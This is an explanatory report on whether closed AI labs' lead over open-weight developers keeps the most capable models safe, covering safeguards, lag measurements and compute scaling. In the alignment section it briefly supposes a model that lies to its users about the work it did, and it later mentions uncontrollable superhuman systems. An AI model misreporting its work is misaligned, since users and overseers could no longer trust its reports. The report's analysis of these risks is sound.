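# Closed AI labs, open-weight developers and the safety of the most capable models

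## Closed labs, open-weight developers and the case for staying ahead

A handful of companies build the world's most capable AI models and keep them on their own servers, where customers pay to use them. Other companies, most of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these are some months behind. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI find this reassuring. They reason that if the leading companies take care over how their models behave, and if they stay ahead, the most powerful AI will have been built with that care. This reasoning, which this report calls the lead argument, has five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

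### What model weights are

The AI model behind a chatbot is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Amazon's new model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Producing the weights of a leading model through training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who has it.

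The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models vary in how much access they allow. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists models that no outsider can use, models available through a chat application, models that customers can access from their own software, and models that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own data) without receiving the weights.

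A developer that keeps the model file to itself can monitor how people use the model, correct it, block particular users and withdraw it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used several of these powers in June 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5 that month, it added filters that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days so that its staff could study attacks that unfold over many requests. It planned to narrow the filters after launch because they also caught harmless questions. Such a correction reaches every user because they all depend on the same service.

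On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would comply but disputed the grounds for the order, which the company believed was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* explained that the company had no practical way to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned around the end of the month, after the government relaxed the controls.

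No government could have done the same to an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It also does not see what people ask the model on their own machines, where they can train the safeguards away.

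Many customers like open weights for these reasons. A hospital can keep its records on site, a small team can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect, and nobody can switch the model off. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, launched its model GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 was shut down. According to The Next Web, Z.ai cited the shutdown as evidence that American models are unreliable.

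People often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code and the right to change and share it. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. Licences can fall short too. Meta, for example, attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A few developers do publish everything, including a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The weights matter most for safety, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

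### The developers in December 2026

The leading closed labs are Anthropic, which sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI, which sells GPT-6 Astra; and Google, which sells the Gemini models. China dominates open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Its main developers are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, which makes the GLM series; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Outside China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have published weights for years.

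Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, the first open-weight model it developed itself. Amazon (2026) said it released Ergo because customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and customise with their own data.

Some closed labs also release open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Both companies still count as closed labs because they keep the weights of their strongest models private.

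### Alignment and safeguards

Public arguments about open weights tend to conflate alignment with safeguards. Alignment is how closely a model's own aims and conduct match what its developer and users legitimately intend. Safeguards are measures against misuse by people, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products with different safeguards, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to organisations that have applied and passed a check, for instance to do defensive security work. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, its automated tests found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, about as much as in Opus 4.8.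 It expected the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. A security team with access to Mythos therefore gets whatever alignment the model has, without the cyber safeguards.

The reverse is also possible. Fable's filters are separate AI systems that screen for misuse. If Anthropic fitted them to a model that lied to its users about the work it had done, they would still stop a request for help with a cyberattack but would do nothing about the lying.

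Alignment and preventing misuse overlap somewhat. Anthropic's tests use a single measure of misaligned behaviour that includes deception and going along with a user's misuse, so a model's refusals are some evidence about both its alignment and its resistance to misuse. But the argument for staying ahead is about alignment, and evidence that a company has strong filters does not by itself support it.

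### The five premises

Set out in full, the lead argument runs as follows.

1. Closed labs have the most capable models, by a margin that matters.
2. The margin lasts.
3. A lasting margin lets their models dominate.
4. Those models are aligned, and better aligned than the followers' models.
5. Staying ahead does not wear that alignment away.

Conclusion: the AI that shapes events is aligned.

The argument depends heavily on some of its wording. A margin "matters" in the first premise if it changes what people can do with the models. A few extra points on a test may not do that, but finding software flaws that no rival model can find probably would. The second premise requires the lead to last through the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to shape events, however long that takes. "Dominate" could mean that the leaders' models win most of the customers, do most of the important research,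 or can hold off attacks by weaker models, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The fourth premise combines a comparative claim, that the leaders' models are better aligned than the followers', with an absolute one, that the leaders' models are aligned. The conclusion depends on the absolute claim, since even the best-aligned model can fall short of being aligned well enough to trust with great power. The fifth premise is included because a company has to move fast to stay ahead, and may test less when it hurries.

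The first three premises do not concern safety. If they hold, a badly aligned model would reach a dominant position just as surely as a well aligned one. So if the fourth or fifth premise fails while the first three hold, the lead makes matters worse.

### The labs' own reasons for staying at the frontier

No lab has published the argument in exactly this form. Anthropic comes closest, in documents written over three years that make somewhat different cases.

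The earliest argument for staying ahead is about research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave several reasons why a company that cares about safety must work on frontier models, meaning the most capable yet built. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers by a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce convincing proof of the danger.

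Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind involves a trade-off, because it could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It cited the first Claude as an example of restraint. The company trained the model in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released a version only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had shrunk. None of these reasons requires a lab to be first, since a lab in close second place could do the same research.

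In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Commercial success is part of the bet because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This argument is close to the comparative half of the fourth premise. They are much more cautious about the absolute half, writing that training is still far from perfect, that any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, and that people must therefore be able to notice and correct this.

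OpenAI argued similarly in its 2018 Charter that a company hoping to influence the effects of advanced AI had to be at the cutting edge of capability, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expressed a fear close to the fifth premise, that a race in the late stages of development would leave no time for adequate precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

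A third version of the case for staying ahead concerns authoritarian states. In a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the primary concern was that authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party, might build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. This concern applies whether or not a model has open weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

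Amodei's remedies are meant to preserve the American lead. They include keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which in his view cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and stopping the large-scale training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. His second concern is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open weights are potentially riskier. To address it, he proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He opposes a ban on open weights, and argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

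### Those who reject the argument

Amodei was answering an open letter. In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the protest letter, which 25 companies had signed (Fortune, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that did not sign.

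Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but denies that this makes closed models safer. It argues that a closed model can also be stolen or misused, and can fail in ways no outsider can detect. Concentrating the most advanced AI in a few companies, it adds, creates single points of failure. In its view, attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and a broad community of researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. Its signatories also want American leadership, but they would measure it by how widely the country uses AI rather than by a single frontier model.

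Anthropic replied, in Amodei's statement, that wide access could as easily favour the attacker. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Some critics suspected a commercial motive, which Amodei denies. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy".

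An advocate of open weights can accept that closed labs are ahead and will stay there, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, does. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends, among others, his own essays on why open models will always trail closed ones in performance and how they can complement them in the economy. Such an advocate disputes that safety should depend on that lead. Özcan and colleagues take a position between the camps and would let a developer publish a model's weights only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

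Other critics want nobody to race, whether with open weights or closed ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. These critics reject the premise of Anthropic's bet, that powerful AI is coming regardless. They argue that every company competing at the frontier gives the others a reason to hurry, so the careful labs help create the situation they use to justify competing.

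These critics can also cite Anthropic itself, which in 2023 described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people and no one should build very advanced AI. In that case, the company saw its job as sounding the alarm. It added that such a world might look like a harmless one until very powerful systems existed. A lab that looks for signs of danger in its own frontier models could then find them too late, and its lead would only have brought the danger sooner.

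## How far open-weight models are behind, and how the lag is measured

The first premise of the lead argument is that closed labs have the most capable models, by a margin that matters. They are ahead on most broad comparisons from 2026, but the size of the margin is much less clear. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail range from about five weeks to ten months, and some of the estimates that differ most are for the same model in the same week.

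### Lag, score gap and forward-looking gap

The lag is the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model, on one measure and one date. The forward-looking gap is the time that open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model. Nobody can observe it until they have done so, so any current figure is a forecast.

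These quantities can move in different directions. When a closed lab releases a much stronger model, the score gap grows immediately and the forward-looking gap probably grows too. The lag does not change, because closed models passed the open-weight model's level on the same date as before. The score gap can also disappear while a lag remains, if closed models stop improving for a while. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the general index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, for roughly a year after March 2023. An open-weight model that matched GPT-4 in December 2023 would have had a score gap of zero and a lag of nine months.

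yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gave a real case from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a blend of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was short. But Claude Fable 5, then about a week old, scored 60. The lag took no account of that jump. It also treats all months alike, though closed labs may gain more in some than in others. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, made this point about a Chinese model released in July: it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

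### A worked example

Raschka (2026) calculated the lag on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the company changes the tests in its Intelligence Index between versions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as a single estimate of general capability across the company's tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 31 points lower, at 337. To find the lag, Raschka looked for the earliest closed model with at least 337 points, which was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

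Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew over those 29 days even though its abilities stayed the same. A published model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it, so a chart of the lag has a sawtooth shape. If open-weight developers published a new leader every 100 days, each 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would average 114 days and reach 164 just before each release, but a measurement taken on launch day would show only the minimum of 64.

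The lag also depends on which launch date is used. Moonshot's customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through the company's service from 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, the lag was 52 days. The October date is the better guide to what Moonshot can build, though the November date better reflects when the public can download and modify a model.

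Raschka's chart shows no steady trend in the lag of earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind. It only matched Claude Fable 5, so it trailed the leading Chinese model by about three months.

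On the same figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores above Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. The forward-looking gap, meaning the time open-weight developers took to pass Fable 5, was therefore at most 148 days. Some mid-year forecasts of the lag were too low and others too high. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to past lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around 3 December, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

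scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, was more pessimistic about the followers. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April for selected users and that scaling01 put slightly above Fable 5. Trend lines suggested that Chinese models would need about 11 months from April to match it, or between eight and nine if the fastest-improving Chinese labs kept up their pace. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 after seven, admittedly on a different index.

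### The main estimates

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is the most common basis for estimates of the general lag. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which puts models and tests on a single scale. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*, and each test gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which reflects how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half of it right. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on this scale, as long as results from other models link the tests.

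In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points. At times there was no gap. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the best closed model.

Epoch AI's May 2026 update covered the first five months of the year. For each day, Epoch found the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The matching rule is lenient toward open-weight models. Epoch recalculated its scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at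 least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

The two reports are only weak evidence that the lag grew between them. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch had changed its procedure. The first report averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the second averaged it over days, which includes the lag's growth between releases.

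When Epoch AI launched this index, it said that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. If the conversion still holds, a gap of 8 points means that the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

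Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months directly from METR's task lengths, in what it calls a simplified reproduction. In its fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power 0.8). That is a smaller advantage than Epoch's average implies, though by 1 September the gap on Epoch's index had narrowed to 5 points, or about one doubling. Mozilla also found that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but the way other forecasts turned out is a reason not to rely on that.

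Mozilla concludes from its fit that either an open-weight or a closed model will do for tasks under eight hours, and that neither will do for tasks over twelve. If so, the lead changes what people can do only for tasks between those lengths. The limits must be approximate, since a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a user may need a much higher success rate. The conclusion is still useful because it suggests that users wouldn't notice a leading model's advantage on every task.

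In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject measuring the lag with a single trend line. They argue that each test is useful only for a time, because developers train towards it until it no longer separates their models. They split the history into an early era of scaling, an era of reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and the present era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era they chose a set of tests, ran most of them themselves, scaled the results on each test so that the best was 100, and averaged the scaled scores. They then measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of the era. Matching o1-preview took 8.5 months and matching Claude Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months, and they conclude that the time halves with each era.

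The halving of the lag is based on only three eras and depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. Open-weight developers took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out soon after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests. Closed labs had also begun to release models more often. A new frontier model appeared every 120 days on average in the reasoning era, while OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days in the agent era. The lag therefore shrank in months but not in model generations. It was about two frontier releases for o1-preview and about three for Opus 4.5.

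A simpler method uses no blended score. It sets thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 such crossings up to the spring of 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, which is the opposite of what SemiAnalysis found.

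This method counts a gap only once it has closed, so the current figure leaves out the most persistent gaps. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives an example from WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview came out, no open-weight model had caught up with o1 on that test.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from the tests. Once questions and answers are public, they can end up in a model's training data. A developer that filters them out can still train the model on thousands of similar problems. Either way, the score rises more than the ability the test was meant to measure. Training on a rival's outputs may have the same effect.

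When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index in October 2026, the measured gap between the same open-weight and closed models widened. On older versions of the index, the gap had shrunk from 6 points at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), to 3 points by September. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, in which tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. In early December, the gap was still 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

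Leaked questions may not explain all of this. Version 5 also introduced different and harder tasks, and a point on the new scale may not equal a point on the old one. Open-weight models also don't do badly on every private test. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported results for FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test that counts a change only if the software's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. But on the index as a whole, no model whose weights were already public scored above 32. The score gap to models anyone could download was 26 points at the end of October, and it more than halved a week later when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

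The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar effect on the lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched closed models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing any results, and found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

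CAISI's scale also shows roughly what such a lag means in practice. GPT-5.5, which came out a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. That difference matters by most standards, at least for the kinds of task in CAISI's set.

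CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's overall capability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On the Intelligence Index, as mentioned above, the same model was only 3.4 months behind. Some of CAISI's results, in per cent, suggest why two sets of tests can differ so much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
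|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Every model gets nearly full marks on the mathematics test, so it could not show even a large lead. PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, is private and also much harder. Comparing public with private tests therefore partly means comparing easy with hard ones, and leaked questions may explain less of the difference than it seems. This hardly matters for the size of the lead, because easy tests and leaked tests both hide it, and the hard tests are closer to the work that is supposed to justify a frontier model's price.

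The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the model took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the end of a lead that earlier estimates had put at six to twelve months. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None tested long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and few tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

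For Kimi K3 as a whole, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The Intelligence Index gave more than half its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, while Epoch's index adjusts for the difficulty of each test. thezvi guessed that the lag was six months.

The lag on individual skills is often longer than the general average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the hacking lag at four to seven months.

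Closed models tend to do better on long and open-ended work. In September Mozilla listed professional knowledge work as an area where they lead. On one test of such work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own composite score, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

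Testers also have to decide how much time and computing a model may use. Kimi K3 averaged 56 minutes per task on a test of long office assignments, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A tester who lets every model finish will see a smaller gap than one who sets a deadline. CAISI caps the number of tokens on its agent tests, which may lower the scores of models that need many attempts. A cap on spending can favor open-weight models, because they are often cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task on its index at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester with a fixed budget could let Kimi run for longer.

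Small choices in the set-up can lower a model's score by several points. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. Open-weight models can also score lower because many companies host them and some do so badly. Testers with private questions often avoid the developer's own service so as not to reveal the questions, and may end up using a host whose copy performs worse. This would make the lag look longer than it is, especially on private tests. CAISI guarded against this by running the weights on its own servers and first reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

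Each of these choices is defensible, since a web designer and a mathematician have good reason to want different tests. But the hard private tests seem more relevant to the lead argument, which is about what the most capable AI can do that other AI cannot. They suggest a lag of six to ten months in the first half of 2026, rather than three or four. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably shortened that lag, though the 12-point gap on version 5 of the Intelligence Index suggests that the 64-day figure understates it.

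### Models the labs have not released

All these figures compare models that have been released or that some outsiders have been able to test. Closed labs usually have stronger models in house. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

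The evidence on when Mythos came into use is firmer. Scaling01 notes, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the company's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, though this may not have been the exact version announced on 7 April. The public got a model of about that level on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out. So for 105 days, Anthropic may have been able to use a capability that ordinary customers could not buy.

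The lag is much longer if it is measured from when a lab's own staff start using a model. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in February, Ergo was 282 days behind what Anthropic's staff had been using. The delay between internal use and release also helps to explain the excitement over Kimi K3 in July. scaling01 suspected at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. Fable 5.1 came out about six weeks later.

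Public figures are therefore a lower bound on the lead that a closed lab's own staff have over anyone who relies on published weights. They are a less reliable lower bound on the lead over the developers of those weights, who also have unreleased models. Moonshot's staff, for example, presumably used Kimi K3.1 Pro before 23 October. The lead over developers is at least as large as the public figures only if closed labs wait at least as long as those developers to release a model. American labs probably wait longer, since by most accounts they spend more time on safety testing.

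The relevant lead depends on what the model is used for. Customers and most criminals choose among released models, so the public lead applies to them. A lab that uses AI to design its next model works with the best one it has, even if it is unreleased, and a government with early access might do the same. For them the lead could easily be twice the public figure. If the delay before release is again three to four months, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six or seven. Outsiders cannot check this because the delay varies from model to model and they usually learn its length only afterwards, if at all.

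## Whether a lead in computing power gives a lasting lead in ability

The lead argument also depends on the closed labs staying ahead. The main reason to expect that they will is that a company with more customers can buy more computing power, and models trained with more computing power are generally better. But each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power than the last. So even if the leaders outspend everyone by a wider margin every year, their lead in ability could grow, hold steady or shrink. Which of these happens depends to a surprising degree on how one measures ability.

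### A follower on a fixed budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two imaginary developers. The leader multiplies its spending on training by about 3.6 every year, in line with the growth of the largest models between 2010 and 2022. The follower, which the paper calls "meek", never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Its models still improve, because each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power and better algorithms make that computing power about 2.8 times as productive. The follower's effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about fourfold a year, and the leader's grows about fourteenfold.

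They measured ability by loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting text. In their formula, loss is 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, where *C* is effective compute. No amount of compute takes the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The leader approaches that floor first, so the gap widens for some years. The gap then shrinks towards zero, because the leader has little left to gain while the follower keeps improving. Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

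A second version of the model fixes the follower's budget for running an AI model instead of training one. The gap then closes much sooner, because each year the same money runs a model that is effectively nine times larger. This follower resembles someone who downloads open weights and pays only for the hardware. Some evidence supports this version. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models at any price. The evidence for the training version is weaker. Among models with a fixed number of weights, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap to the best model seemed constant or growing, and Gundlach and colleagues call those data inconclusive.

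### Measures on which the gap closes

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result depends on the choice of measure. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a correction of their own earlier claim.

Let *P*(*C*) be the score that a model with effective compute *C* gets on some measure, and suppose that the score changes smoothly and never falls as *C* rises. Both developers start from the same effective compute, *C*₀. After *t* years the leader has *b*^*t* × *C*₀ and the follower has *a*^*t* × *C*₀, with *b* > *a* > 1. The measure is meek if, for every such *a*, *b* and *C*₀,

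lim (*t* → ∞) [*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀)] = 0.

This means that the gap between the two scores eventually disappears, no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows. If the gap does not disappear, the measure is "mighty", and the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' scores can only rise, neither can pass the limit, and both developers' effective compute grows without end, so the scores approach the same ceiling. A percentage score on a test is meek because it cannot exceed 100%. If open-weight models are closing the gap on such a test, that is partly because the test has a maximum score.

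For measures without a limit, the boundary is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. Provided the measure grows in a reasonably regular way, it is meek if and only if

*P*(*C*) / log log *C* → 0 as *C* → ∞,

which means that it grows more slowly than log log *C*. To see where the boundary comes from, take the logarithm of each developer's compute. The leader's is *t* log *b* + log *C*₀ and the follower's is *t* log *a* + log *C*₀, and the ratio between them approaches log *b* / log *a*. A second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. On log log *C* itself, then, the gap neither closes nor keeps growing.

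With natural logarithms, log log *C* rises only from 1.9 to 4.1 as *C* goes from a thousand to 10^26. The measures with no ceiling that researchers use all seem to grow faster than this, so in practice the gap closes if the measure has a ceiling and otherwise persists.

### A worked example

The arithmetic in this example is this report's own. Let loss be *C*^(−0.154), leaving out the floor, and let both developers start with *C* = 1. Each year, the follower's effective compute triples (*a* = 3) and the leader's grows twelvefold (*b* = 12). Fogelson and colleagues use similar rates, about 3.8 and 11.4.

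| Years from the start | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Loss gap | Follower's loss as a multiple of the leader's | Follower's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 72 | 11.2 |

The loss gap is 3^(−0.154*t*) − 12^(−0.154*t*). It peaks at about 0.29 when *t* = ln(ln 12 / ln 3) / (0.154 × ln 4), or 3.8 years, and falls to about 0.03 by year 20. But if loss is treated as an error rate, the gap in log(1/error) is 0.154 × *t* × ln 4, which grows without limit by about 0.21 a year. The multiples in the table reflect this growth. After 20 years both developers make few errors, but the follower makes 72 times as many as the leader.

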